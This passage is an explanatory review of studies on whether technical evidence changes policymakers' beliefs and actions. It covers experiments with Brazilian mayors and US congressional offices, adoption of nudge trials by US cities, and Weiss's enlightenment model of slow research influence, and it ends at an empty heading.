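# How policymakers change their judgments in response to technical evidence: what studies show

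## What it means for a policymaker to change their mind

A policymaker is anyone who makes or prepares public policy: an elected politician, a member of their staff, a civil servant or a senior appointed official. Technical evidence means findings from research, testing or measurement, including demonstrations of what a system can do. It does not include opinion polls, lobbying or personal appeals. Social scientists have studied whether technical evidence changes what policymakers think and do since at least the 1970s. Much of the older work examined how governments use research in general. Over roughly the past decade, political scientists and economists have also run experiments on officials.

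The question matters to people who work on AI risk, the chance that advanced artificial intelligence will cause serious harm through misuse or by acting outside human control. Some of them publish test results and stage demonstrations, expecting officials who see this evidence to act. That expectation combines several kinds of change that can happen separately.

### Five outcomes

Attention means that an official notices an issue and spends time on it. A factual belief is an estimate of how the world is, such as how much a preschool program raises test scores. A policy preference is a view about what the government should do. Personal action is what one official does on the record, such as casting a vote, introducing a bill or giving a speech. Adopted policy is what the government puts into force.

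Suppose a city councillor reads a study that finds speed cameras cut crashes at busy junctions by a fifth. The councillor may start raising road safety at every meeting, yet keep their old estimate of how well cameras work because the study comes from another country. Or they may accept the study's estimate and still oppose cameras because they dislike automated fines. A councillor who comes to support cameras may stay silent because the party leader opposes them, or may propose them and lose the vote. The city may also install cameras the following year because the national government has begun to pay for them, even if no councillor's beliefs have changed.

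*Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) uses a similar sequence of six steps: the researcher sends out the results, users read and understand them, users cite them, users try to adopt them, the results influence a decision, and the results are applied. In a postal survey of 1,129 Canadian social scientists, the main barrier was at the first step, between sending out no results and sending out some. Because the respondents were the researchers themselves, the later steps measure what academics believed about their own influence. The order of the steps also implies that each one depends on the one before, but the city that installs cameras for the money is a counterexample.

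Landry and colleagues also describe three ways of using research. Instrumental use means that a finding leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Conceptual use means that research supplies new ideas and changes how people understand a problem, without altering a decision. Symbolic use means that people cite research to justify a view they already hold. A citation in a speech is therefore weak evidence of a changed mind, because the politician may have settled on the policy first and sent an aide to find a study afterward. Carol Weiss's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) makes finer distinctions, setting out seven ways of thinking about research use.

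### Who decides, and who briefs them

The four groups of policymakers below control different things and get their information from different people. The division is rough. In parliamentary systems, for instance, the ministers who head departments are usually elected politicians too.

| Group | What they decide | Who usually briefs them |
|---|---|---|
| Elected politicians | Votes on laws and budgets; which bills to sponsor; for mayors and other elected executives, which programs to run | Their own staff, party colleagues, civil servants, lobbyists, constituents |
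| Politicians' staff | Which papers and visitors reach the politician; the first wording of bills, questions and speeches | Interest groups, researchers, agency officials, legislative research services |
| Civil servants | The detail of rules and programs; which options go up to ministers or agency heads | In-house analysts, commissioned researchers, the organizations they regulate |
| Senior appointees | An agency's priorities; final approval of its rules; advice to the head of government | Civil servants below them, personal advisers, sometimes company executives directly |

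Senior policymakers often have no time to read research findings and may rely on briefings from program officers and mid-level ministry staff, according to *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023). The people who prepare those briefings also filter the evidence. *Who do bureaucrats believe?* (Doberstein, 2016) reports that government analysts use heuristics, or mental shortcuts, to sift outside research and advice.

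Information can also travel down a hierarchy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, invited Brazilian mayors to a session about research on letters that remind taxpayers to pay. When the researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, both the mayors and their tax officials estimated the letters' effect more accurately because of the mayors' attendance. A study that surveys only one group can therefore miss other people whom a finding reached. Results for mayors, who can order a letter sent, also may not hold for legislators, who must assemble a majority.

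### Prior, posterior and belief updating

Researchers who study learning call a person's belief before seeing evidence the prior, and the belief afterward the posterior. Belief updating is the change from one to the other. The belief may be about how likely something is or how large it is, and updating can change the person's best guess, their certainty, or both. An official who expects a program to raise school attendance by 10 percent, and then reads a large study that finds 10 percent, keeps the same best guess but has reason to be more certain of it. A questionnaire that asks only for best guesses would not detect an increase in certainty.

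Vivalt and Coville measured both what people believed beforehand and how they responded to evidence. At World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, they asked government officials, aid-agency staff and researchers to assign probabilities to a range of possible program effects, then showed them study results and asked again. The government officials initially expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain, although they reported knowing the programs less well. The groups did not differ significantly in how biased their responses to the new results were. If Vivalt and Coville had asked for opinions only afterward, the officials' higher expectations might have looked like a failure to learn from the evidence.

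In a separate experiment on early-childhood programs, Hjort and colleagues collected only best guesses from Brazilian officials. They could tell that the officials moved toward the findings, but not whether the shift was too large or too small. Judging that requires a Bayesian benchmark, the change in belief that probability theory prescribes given the prior and the precision of the evidence.

### How researchers study the question

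In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to see different information and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers beyond chance variation must come from the information. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, showed local and state policymakers across the United States established expert findings on three policy debates. Their beliefs and preferences moved toward the evidence, both in comparisons between officials and in comparisons of the same official's answers. According to Thomas (2022), in *The Advent of Survey Experiments in Politics and International Relations*, the method is attractive because it aims to combine a causal estimate with results that generalize to a wider population. But it covers few of the five outcomes. Respondents are made to look at evidence they might never attend to in a busy office,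 they usually answer within minutes, and their answers don't affect any vote or budget. They may also say what they think the researchers want to hear.

A field experiment, such as the Brazilian tax-letter study, randomly varies what officials receive in their real work and then measures what they do. Hjort and colleagues drew their sample from mayors attending a national convention, randomly assigned 881 of them to receive an invitation to the 45-minute session, and kept 937 as a comparison group. The later telephone survey asked whether the municipality was sending reminders. Unlike most other designs, this one can follow evidence through to adopted policy, but it is less good at showing why the evidence worked. The mayors learned three things together: that reminder letters exist, that a trusted municipal association thought them worth a session, and that trials had found them effective.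 Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without the evidence might have had as much effect. Researchers also cannot randomize everything that matters, such as a financial crisis or a media scandal, and *Field Experimental Work on Political Institutions*, a review of the method, acknowledges that it doesn't suit some questions.

Interview studies ask officials to explain how they decide. In *Decision Making at the State and Local Level*, Mason (2016) interviewed public officials in Idaho and concluded that they see science as only one of several factors to consider. Interviews can reveal influences that a researcher might not think to include in a questionnaire, such as a deadline or a rival committee. But they rely on officials' own accounts, and people do not always report their reasons accurately.

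A case account reconstructs a single decision from documents, memoirs, press reports and participants' recollections. It can cover presidents and ministers, who rarely take part in experiments, and it can trace an influence that took ten years to take effect, but it has no comparison group. If a minister read a report in March and announced a new policy in May, the account establishes the order of events, but the minister might have done the same without the report.

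### The effect of the offer and the effect of receipt

Officials ignore much of what people send them, so a field experiment gives two estimates of how well information works. The effect of the offer is the average difference between all officials who were offered the information, including the many who never looked at it, and all those who were not. The effect of receipt is the estimated effect on those who took it up, which is larger.

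In Brazil, 37.9 percent of the invited mayors came to the session. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending raised the chance that a municipality used reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points, compared with a rate of 31.7 percent in the comparison group. Multiplying this effect by the attendance rate gives an effect of about 4 points for being invited. The effect of attending is the relevant one for judging whether the findings persuade those who hear them, but someone deciding whether to pay for a program of briefings should use the effect of being invited, because any such program will have no-shows.

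The larger number depends on the assumption that an invitation has no effect on a mayor who stays away. This is not perfectly true, because the researchers later emailed the absent mayors a link to a written summary, but few of them clicked the link. The estimate also applies to mayors who attend when invited, and younger and college-educated mayors were more likely to attend. It is imprecise too, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 percent confidence interval of about zero to about 21 points.

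### Four views, and the questions that divide them

One view is that officials lack information: they would choose better policies if sound findings reached them in a form they could use.

A second view is that research influences officials indirectly and over years, by changing which problems they see and how they understand them. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, therefore criticize the idea that a single decision-maker starts with a question, searches for studies, weighs them and applies the answer.

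On a third view, officials engage in politically motivated reasoning, judging evidence by whether it suits what they already want or believe. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared the factual beliefs of American officials and the public, and found that the officials were better informed but just as divided by party.

In the fourth view, focusing events play the main role. These are sudden, widely noticed events, such as disasters, that draw political attention to a problem. Findings matter less in this view, and they influence officials mostly after such an event has led them to look for a response.

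These views are partly compatible, since a legislator could be ignorant of one issue and partisan about another. But the views lead to different predictions on several questions that researchers can study.

One question is whether officials give strong evidence more weight than weak evidence. If they mainly lack information, a large, careful study should change their judgments more than a small one. But if they mainly want to defend their political views, whether a finding supports those views should matter more than the quality of the study.

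Another question is whether information changes what legislators do. A legislator risks nothing by answering a survey but can lose the support of party leaders, donors or voters over a vote, so a real change of belief may not lead to a different vote.

Officials' own reports of what persuades them may also be unreliable. An official may credit research because doing so sounds responsible, or may have forgotten where an idea came from. If ideas spread slowly through many conversations, as the second view holds, such forgetting is to be expected because there is no single source to remember.

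Findings from other policy fields may not carry over to AI risk. Tax reminder letters are cheap, several randomized trials have tested them, and they add to the budget of the mayor who adopts them. Hjort and colleagues caution that changed beliefs may lead to policy less readily when a measure is expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive. Rules for advanced AI can be all three. Much of the evidence for them concerns harms larger than any that have yet occurred, and comes from tests of systems that their developers may replace within months.

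## The view that officials lack information and will use it when it reaches them

People who hold this view note that researchers have tested many public programs, but most officials who could use the results have never seen them. The American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials holds more than 10,000 studies, according to *Informing Policy with Research in Brazil* by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials and encourage governments to use the results. Some poor policies may therefore survive only because nobody has told the officials in charge about better ones. J-PAL concludes more cautiously from the Brazilian tax-letter experiment that a lack of access to findings may limit how often governments adopt policies that work.

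The argument is most plausible for small governments. The average municipality in the Brazilian experiment had about 21,000 residents, and a mayor of a town that size probably has nobody on staff who reads evaluation research. But the argument holds only if officials also want their policies to work and can change them. Hjort and colleagues point out that information might make no difference if leaders were self-interested, faced too little electoral competition to bother changing policy, or had little control over it. Evidence for the view therefore has to show that governments act differently after officials receive findings, not just that officials find the research interesting.

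### Reminder letters in Brazil

The best evidence comes from the tax-letter experiment, because Hjort and colleagues followed a finding through to adopted policy. They worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association that trains mayors and represents them to the federal government. The organizers invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the experiment, and those who attended gave up time they could have spent networking or in other sessions at the association's convention.

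A Brazilian instructor spent half an hour explaining what an impact evaluation is, showing a sample reminder letter, and presenting trial results, chiefly a 12 percent increase in tax compliance. The instructor also said the letters worked because they stated the deadline, mentioned fines and audits, and told recipients that most people pay on time. The mayors then had 15 minutes for questions and left with a printed summary.

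Attending raised the use of reminders by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Since 37.9 percent of invited mayors attended, an invitation raised it by about 3.9 points. If that estimate holds for all 881 invited municipalities, about 34 of them sent reminders because of the invitation, or one for every 26 mayors invited. That may still be good value, since the mayors were already at the convention and an email costs almost nothing. The 10.3-point estimate has a wide margin of error, which applies to these figures too.

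The researchers measured the outcome through telephone interviews, and mayors who had attended might have given answers to please them. To guard against this, Hjort and colleagues also interviewed the head of each municipality's tax department, using interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited. The estimated effect was about 10 points in the tax officials' answers and 11 in the mayors'. Neither estimate is statistically significant by itself, but their similarity makes it less likely that the mayors were only trying to please the researchers. The researchers could not observe whether more people in these municipalities then paid their taxes.

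Hjort and colleagues consider several other explanations for the result. One is that the mayors may have just learned that reminder letters exist. The researchers respond that the idea was not obscure, since about a third of the comparison municipalities already used reminders. But some mayors in the other two-thirds may never have thought of it.

The session may also have pushed tax collection up the mayors' list of priorities. If so, attendance should have increased the use of other tax collection tools too. The researchers asked about one such tool, financial incentives for paying on time, and found no effect. The letters could also have displaced some other useful policy. In that case, research would still have changed what the municipality did, but residents would have gained less.

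The most serious difficulty is still that a plain recommendation might have worked equally well, though the survey of beliefs helps a little. In the comparison group, officials' estimates of the letters' effect differed from the 12 percent figure by about 7 percentage points on average, and attending reduced this error by a fifth. Attendees therefore remembered some of the research more than a year later. This makes it more likely that the findings contributed to the decision, but it doesn't show that they were necessary.

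In a separate study of beliefs, Brazilian officials gave up lottery tickets to learn research results, so it is unclear why they had not already found the information provided in the experiment. Hjort and colleagues suggest that few organizations in developing countries bring research to political leaders. They also suggest that officials may have too much information, with many groups pressing selected evidence on them. If the problem is that nobody brings findings to mayors, almost any reliable delivery should help. But if mayors already receive too much, they need a way to tell which findings deserve their time, and the association's endorsement may have mattered as much as the session itself.

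### Researchers matched with congressional offices

Members of the US Congress have far more help than a small-town mayor, with their own staff, a legislative research service and frequent visitors bringing reports. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a program that connects researchers with legislators, therefore begins by asking each office what it needs. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a pilot with ten congressional offices in which the program handled 79 requests for evidence about children and young people.

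Crowley, Scott and colleagues then tested the program in a randomized trial with 96 congressional offices in 2019, reported in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. Program staff met with aides in each treated office to learn its goals on child and family policy. They assembled and trained researchers with matching expertise, then arranged meetings between the researchers and the office. Aides could ask for fact sheets, briefings, testimony or comments on the wording of a bill. The program did no lobbying. The comparison offices received publicly available resources based on research.

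To measure the effect, the team read the legislation that these offices introduced in the six months after the program began. Of the 2,029 items, 405 concerned children and families, and the team counted 108 of those as using research evidence. A bill qualified if, for instance, it referred directly to scientific research, reported statistical results or called for a new study.

Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more of the intervention group offices" introduced bills with such language. Penn State's popular account, *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*, instead reports that the supported legislators introduced 23 percent more bills. This is a different claim, because an office that went from one such bill to five would raise the number of bills but not the share of offices introducing them.

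The published wording also leaves unclear whether the 23 percent difference is in percentage points or relative. Across the whole sample, 65 percent of offices introduced at least one qualifying bill. If the two groups were equal in size, a difference of 23 percentage points would mean rates of roughly 77 percent with the program and 54 percent without it, while a relative difference of 23 percent would mean roughly 72 and 58 percent. Either would be a substantial effect. The two groups had not differed in the six months before the trial, and they introduced child and family bills at similar rates during it, so the program seems to have changed what the bills contained.

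The contents of the bills are only indirect evidence of what legislators believed. A citation in a bill, like one in a speech, may only support a decision the office had already made, and a clause that calls for more research may show only that a researcher was present. Crowley and colleagues also surveyed the offices, mostly through legislative assistants and other aides. Staff in the treated offices valued research for understanding issues 7 percent more. The survey found no difference in how much they valued it for making specific decisions or defending positions. The trial did not test whether the program led to different laws.

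These results only partly support the view that officials will use information when it reaches them. Both groups of offices received research material, but the treated offices also had people who found out what each office was working on and answered its questions. The program may therefore have worked more by saving aides time or giving them an expert to call than by correcting mistaken beliefs.

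*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* presents the program as the first approach proven in experiments to increase evidence-informed policymaking. One trial with fewer than a hundred offices is weak support for such a broad claim, and later work has not yet added much. A version of the program now operates in Texas. In *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*, Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues (2024) describe how they adapted it, which health issues legislators prioritized, and how much the participating researchers knew about policy at the start. Menendez, Roebuck and colleagues (2025) evaluate the researchers' training in *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*. These findings are useful for running such a program, but they don't show whether the effect on bills would replicate.

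### Data, stories and local figures

Most research reaches officials as a policy brief of a page or two. If officials are willing to use the findings that reach them, how a brief presents those findings might determine whether they do.

A 2009 trial tested this view with briefs on mammography screening for breast cancer. Two of the four versions relied mainly on data and two on a story. One version of each type gave figures for the whole state, and the other gave local figures. The researchers randomly assigned the versions to legislators, legislative staff and executive branch administrators in six US states, and 291 people responded.

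Legislators, staff and administrators all found the briefs easy to understand and credible, with average ratings between 4.3 and 4.5 on a five-point scale. They differed over which brief they would use. Legislators rated the data brief with state figures most useful, while staff preferred the story with state figures. Among administrators, the version made no statistically significant difference. The researchers concluded that people who write for policymakers should not send the same brief to everyone.

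That advice is sensible, but the trial is weak evidence that briefs change anything. Every participant received a brief, so there was no comparison group without one. The outcome was a stated intention to use the brief, which participants could express without following through. The researchers also divided a small sample into three groups and four versions of the brief, so the difference in preferences between legislators and their aides could easily be due to chance.

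Some of the same researchers later ran a similar trial with local officials, reported in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024). They wrote four briefs on how zoning rules can help prevent obesity. One was a conventional brief in plain language, one told contrasting stories about people living under different zoning rules, one explained risks with graphics and everyday comparisons, and one combined stories with risk explanations. The researchers invited 7,950 elected officials from counties, towns and cities, and 331 completed the survey.

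About 42 percent of them said they were likely to use the brief, with no significant difference between versions. But only 32 percent of those who read the story agreed that it gave local governments a strong reason to act, compared with 59 percent of those who read the conventional brief. So the appeal that stories had for legislative staff in the earlier trial did not carry over to this group and topic.

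Dodson and colleagues nevertheless recommend including local data. Officials who said that local data were important in choosing what to work on had about seven times the odds of saying they would use the brief. But all four versions had the same amount of local data, so this difference between officials doesn't show whether adding local data makes a brief more likely to be used. The estimate is also extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 53. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of local data directly in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, using material for state legislators about harmful childhood experiences. Local economic evidence increased engagement among Democrats only.

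These surveys also put the brief in front of the respondent, whereas an ordinary email has to compete for attention. Rincón García (2021), in *Does scientific evidence capture the attention of policymakers?*, ran a field experiment within a real advocacy campaign aimed at members of the European Parliament. Messages that offered ideas drew more attention than messages that offered empirical evidence, across political groups and regardless of whether members supported the policy. An official may therefore not open a message containing a finding that would have persuaded them.

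### Cities that had the results and did not use them

US cities that had run their own trials are a hard case for the information view, because the findings had already reached them. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examined 73 randomized trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a nudge unit. Nudge units use behavioral science to design small changes, such as a clearer letter, that make people more likely to pay a bill or claim a benefit.

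The cities were unusually well placed to use the results. Their staff helped design the messages, and the cities dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began. The messages were cheap to send, and each city's evidence came from its own residents. Afterward, the nudge unit gave each city a short nontechnical report and a presentation. On average, the new messages raised the outcome each city targeted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15 percent.

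Beginning in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues asked each city department whether it had used a tested message since the trial. Departments had done so in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 percent. The adoption rate was 30 percent when the trial had found a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25 percent when the result was negative or not statistically significant. Forgetfulness does not seem to explain this, because city staff recalled the results correctly in 14 of the 15 cases in which they mentioned them years later.

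The researchers compared adoption rates across several features of the trials and the cities:

| Feature | Adoption rate | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | Smallest third: 17% | Largest third: 38% |
| City population | Below the median: 22% | Above the median: 32% |
| Staff who worked on the trial | All had left: 19% | At least one remained: 33% |
| Type of message | New for the trial: 12% | City already sent a version: 67% |

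Only the last difference is statistically significant. If a trial tested a better version of a letter the city already sent, the city usually kept the better version. If the trial introduced a new letter, the city nearly always stopped sending it, even in two cases where the letter had raised the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organizational inertia, an organization's tendency to continue its existing routines. They divide adoption into two decisions, whether to send a message at all and what it should say. When a city mails a notice every year, it has already made the first decision. Somebody has the address list, the budget and the job of mailing it, so using a better text only requires replacing a file. But to keep sending a reminder created for a trial after the trial ends, somebody has to set up the process and take responsibility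 for it.

The researchers checked some other explanations for the gap. It was about as large for emails and other online messages, so the cost of paper and postage cannot explain it. It also appeared between trials within the same city, so it cannot be only that well-run cities both send more letters and make better use of evidence. That comparison depends on ten cities that ran trials of both kinds. Nobody assigned messages at random to be new or old, so some unmeasured difference between departments could still be involved. When cities did not adopt a new message, they sent nothing at all, which fits the inertia explanation well. If they had disliked the wording, one would expect them to have sent a different version.

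DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt a message that had worked. The respondents were staff involved in successful trials that had led to no change, and 45 officials from other city networks. Both groups said it would help most if decision-makers made it a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence and reminders last. One respondent explained that even when employees see value in evaluation work, if their manager does not expect it of them "it falls off their priority list." Staff may find it more comfortable to blame their leaders than themselves, but they had no obvious reason to play down the need for evidence.

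Experts did not foresee this pattern. The researchers asked 118 people, including academics, nudge-unit staff and government workers, to predict the results. Their guess for the overall adoption rate, 32 percent, was close. But they expected the strength of the evidence to matter much more than it did, and they predicted a gap of only 11 points between old and new messages, when it was 55. Government workers came closer on the gap, but their average guess was still only 22 points.

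DellaVigna and colleagues calculate that the trials would have improved outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points if the cities had adopted every message with a positive effect and the effects had lasted. The actual improvement was 0.89 points, about a third of that.

In the study's 21 trials of messages that cities were already sending, cities adopted the tested version after 9 of the 10 trials with a significant positive result and 5 of the 11 others. The numbers are small, but the difference suggests that city staff respond to findings when acting on them is easy. Some cities also applied what they had learned more widely, by putting similar wording into other messages or running more trials. This wider use was more closely related to the strength of the results, and it did not depend on whether the original message was new. The researchers treat this pattern as exploratory because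 it relies on what city staff happened to mention.

Inertia may also help explain the Brazilian results. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the tax-letter experiment, looking at whether municipalities sent a letter with all three recommended features. In one model, the session persuaded about 42 percent of the attending municipalities that already sent letters to add the features, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 21 percentage points. For municipalities without letters, the chance of taking a given step toward the full policy was about 3 percent. Hjort and colleagues had not recorded which municipalities sent letters before the convention, and a different model of how mayors responded also fits the data. Still, much of the session's effect may have come from improving existing letters.

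A similar pattern appears in foreign aid. DellaVigna and colleagues cite work by Michael Kremer and colleagues on 41 projects with funding from the US Agency for International Development. Innovations that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build one. Using an existing network may also have been cheaper, so inertia is not the only possible explanation.

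### Conditions the successes share

The clearest successes required little of officials. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are inexpensive, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. Mayors had also told them beforehand that they wanted more tax revenue, so the research offered a better way to get it. The congressional program likewise started from each office's existing priorities, and introducing a bill with a paragraph about research takes a member little effort and carries little political risk.

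These conditions help, but they don't guarantee that officials will act. The messages in the US city trials were also cheap, simple and uncontroversial, yet the cities left most of them unused. Having a department head on the project made no clear difference, but having an existing routine that could accommodate the change did help. No such routine exists for a finding that requires a new budget line, team or law, and none of these experiments tested whether giving officials research can bring about changes that large.

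The source of the information matters too. In Brazil, it came through an association that mayors trusted, along with researchers from well-known universities. Because every invited mayor heard from the same source, the experiment could not measure how much that trust contributed. *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (Garcia-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Spain that varied the source. According to a summary by la Caixa Foundation, two think tanks, two newspapers and a prestigious foreign university gave the same advice to local decision-makers in 5,678 municipalities. The think tanks had opposing ideologies, as did the newspapers. The advice was to improve the municipality's Wikipedia page, because earlier research had found that this can increase tourist spending.

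Garcia-Hombrados and colleagues found that adoption of even a cheap and uncontroversial policy, editing a web page, was 65 percent higher when the sender of the information shared the policymaker's ideology. Officials were no more likely to look at information from their own side, but in a follow-up online experiment, a shared ideology affected how far people changed their beliefs about whether the policy worked. A sender with a known ideology may therefore be more persuasive to its own side, while a neutral institution can reach officials of every party but may persuade fewer of those who read its advice.

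## The view that research reaches policy slowly and indirectly

In the 1970s, as the US government funded more social research, scholars began to study whether officials used it. They mostly looked for decisions that a particular study had settled, and they found few. Two explanations from that decade still shape the debate. The psychologist Nathan Caplan argued that researchers and officials live in separate communities and understand each other poorly. The sociologist Carol Weiss argued that research does influence policy, but mostly through general ideas that spread over years. If Weiss was right, a trial that measures officials' responses within months of a briefing will miss much of research's influence.

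### Two communities

In *The Two-Communities Theory and Knowledge Utilization* (1979), Caplan argued that researchers and policymakers differ in values, rewards, language and time horizons. Researchers want an accurate picture of the world and advance by publishing, while officials want a workable response to a problem and get credit for dealing with it. Researchers also write in careful technical terms and may spend years on one question, whereas an official needs a plain answer and may have a week to find it.

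Caplan drew on interviews that he and his colleagues had conducted earlier in the decade with about 200 senior officials in the executive branch of the US government. They asked the officials whether and how they had used social science in their work. Because the team interviewed only officials, it could not show how much researchers differed from them.

For *Social scientists and decision makers look at the usefulness of mental health research*, Weiss and Weiss (1981) interviewed 100 social scientists and 155 officials who worked on mental health, and found that the two groups judged research in much the same ways. The social scientists had not expected this. They overestimated how much politics affected the officials' view of what was useful, and underestimated how much scientific merit did. The most important difference between the groups seemed to be over what counts as using research.

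A survey in Australia also counts against a sharp boundary between researchers and policymakers. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research* (Newman, Cherney and Head, 2015) drew on answers from more than 2,000 policy officials and on 126 interviews with public servants. It concluded that the picture of two communities may be "misleading and flawed," because some officials valued and used academic research much more than others. It also pointed to a division between politicians and administrators that a theory with only two groups leaves out. Newman's *Revisiting The 'Two Communities' Metaphor of Research Utilisation* describes users of academic research as a sizeable minority of public servants. These officials were reporting on themselves and may have exaggerated. Even if they did not, most officials may rarely look at research, so Caplan could still be right about the typical official.

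In the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), a committee advising the US government accepts that there is "a crude truth" in Caplan's distinction. Researchers tend to speak in probabilities and add complications, while political actors want a clear lesson they can act on. But the committee complains that the theory has produced long lists of faults on each side without showing which matter most.

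### The enlightenment model

Weiss presented her alternative in *Research for Policy's Sake* (1977). She wrote that officials use research less to find solutions than "to orient themselves to problems." In this process, which she called enlightenment, concepts and generalizations from many studies spread among officials and the informed public until people take them for granted, and no single study decides a policy.

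The model depends on Weiss's argument, in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), that large organizations often make policy without making a clear decision. Staff in several offices each take a small step that closes off some options, until a policy exists that nobody formally chose. Officials who don't realize they are making a decision won't look for evidence. They act on what they already know, so research can affect the outcome only if they absorbed it earlier.

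*Evaluation for Decisions*, Weiss's 1987 address to fellow evaluators, describes how ideas reach officials who do not read reports. Aides brief them, expert commissions collect the evidence on a problem, and specialists who follow an issue for years pass findings around. A newspaper story about a study gets attention partly because policymakers know that everyone else involved has seen it and will ask them about it. Interest groups also pass on research that helps their case. Weiss observed that legislators are often more receptive to findings from a lobby group than from an academic because they understand what the lobby group wants.

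### Seven meanings of research use

In her 1979 paper, Weiss placed enlightenment among seven meanings that people attach to the use of research:

| Meaning | How research enters policy |
|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven | Basic research leads to applied research, then to development and application |
| Problem-solving | Officials agree on a goal, and research supplies information they need to choose a way to reach it |
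| Interactive | Researchers work on a problem alongside journalists, aides, planners and interest groups, who all contribute what they know |
| Political | Officials have already taken a position and use research as ammunition for it |
| Tactical | Officials use the existence of research, whatever its findings, to deflect criticism or put off a decision |
| Enlightenment | Ideas from many studies gradually change how people think about an issue |
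| Intellectual enterprise | Research and policy influence each other, and both follow the intellectual fashions of their time |

The problem-solving meaning is close to what is usually called instrumental use, and the enlightenment meaning is close to conceptual use. Weiss called hopes for problem-solving "wildly optimistic" because so many conditions have to hold at once. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. Someone must know what information is needed. The research must fit the circumstances, give a clear and well-supported answer, arrive on time, make sense to the people deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests.

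The Brazilian tax-letter experiment met nearly all of these conditions, and it shows direct use of research. This is consistent with Weiss's view, because she allowed that single studies sometimes affect "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions," and sending a reminder letter fits that description.

### What officials could remember

Much of the early evidence for enlightenment comes from the interviews with the 155 mental health officials, who held senior posts in federal, state and local agencies. The interviewers asked whether they consciously used social science research in making decisions, and how. Weiss reports that 11 percent said they never did, 22 percent said they did not do so consciously, and 10 percent said they used it but could not describe how. Half named general uses, such as keeping up with the field or getting a sense of direction, and only 7 percent described specific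 ones.

One of the specific answers came from a federal official whose agency had shifted its emphasis toward outpatient care after data indicated that such care could serve most alcoholics. A more typical official described answering every proposal to build more institutions for children by saying that research had shown the children did not need them. That official credited research for a firm view of the problem but named no study, which is conceptual use as Weiss understood it.

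The answers were so favorable to research that Weiss and her colleagues at first doubted them, but the details persuaded them that the officials were sincere. The officials could still have been mistaken about how much research had influenced them. The interviewers pressed hard for examples, but they had no record of what each official had read and no comparison group of similar officials who had read less.

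### Truth tests and utility tests

In a study published in 1980, Weiss and her colleague Michael Bucuvalas also had officials judge actual research. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, notes from a class where Weiss was the guest speaker, they took 50 studies funded by the National Institute of Mental Health and reduced each to a two-page abstract of its question, methods, findings and implications. They tried to match the studies to each official's job, so that someone responsible for alcoholism services would read about alcoholism.

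The officials rated the studies on their methods, their fit with the political climate and with agency policy, and how clearly they showed what to do next. They also said whether they would be likely to rely on the findings if the issue came up. Weiss and Bucuvalas analyzed which characteristics were associated with officials being willing to rely on a study.

Weiss and Bucuvalas (1980) concluded that officials apply two tests to research. The truth test is whether they can trust it, either because its methods are sound or because its findings agree with what they already know. The utility test is whether it gives them any direction, either by pointing to a feasible action or by challenging current policy and offering another way to see the problem.

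Officials rated research more useful when it challenged their agency's policy, and they had less interest in studies that confirmed what everyone believed. This surprised Weiss, who had expected research quality to matter a little and agreement with officials' beliefs to matter a lot. Officials found the challenging research useful for thinking, but when a study undermined accepted ideas in the field, they wanted time to consult and reconsider before doing anything differently.

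This does not mean that officials welcome evidence against their own opinions, since a civil servant who privately doubts the agency's policy may agree with a study that challenges it. Officials also rated only how useful a study would be, hypothetically, and the same person rated how challenging it was. An official who liked a study for some other reason could have rated it highly on both. A stronger test would randomly vary whether an otherwise identical abstract supported or contradicted agency policy, and record what officials did with it.

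### How a drug program lost support

Weiss later studied a case in which good evidence took years to show any effect on policy. In the DARE program, uniformed police officers taught children in the last years of elementary school how to refuse drugs. Between 60 and 80 percent of US school districts ran it. Then evaluators began to find that children who had taken the classes were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers than those who had not.

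Her team chose four states where researchers had done a statewide randomized evaluation, and interviewed the people who selected drug prevention programs in four districts in each state. Some districts had kept DARE for benefits the evaluations did not measure. Pupils got to know a police officer as a person, and the schools and police had started to cooperate. Staff also trusted their own experience of the program over studies from elsewhere. Yet many of the districts had cut back or dropped DARE by the time of the interviews, about eight years after the first evaluation evidence appeared.

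The enlightenment model would predict that delay. But Weiss acknowledged that teenage drug use had stopped looking like a crisis by then. Districts might therefore have lost interest in DARE even without the evaluations, and the interviews cannot separate the two causes.

Weiss also found less enlightenment in the US Congress than in the bureaucracy. Members spent about ten minutes a day reading, mostly press material that their aides had selected, and learned most things by talking to people. When politicians used research, it was usually to support a position they already held. Her evidence for slow diffusion therefore applies better to civil servants, who may work on the same subject for decades, than to legislators.

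### What would count against the view

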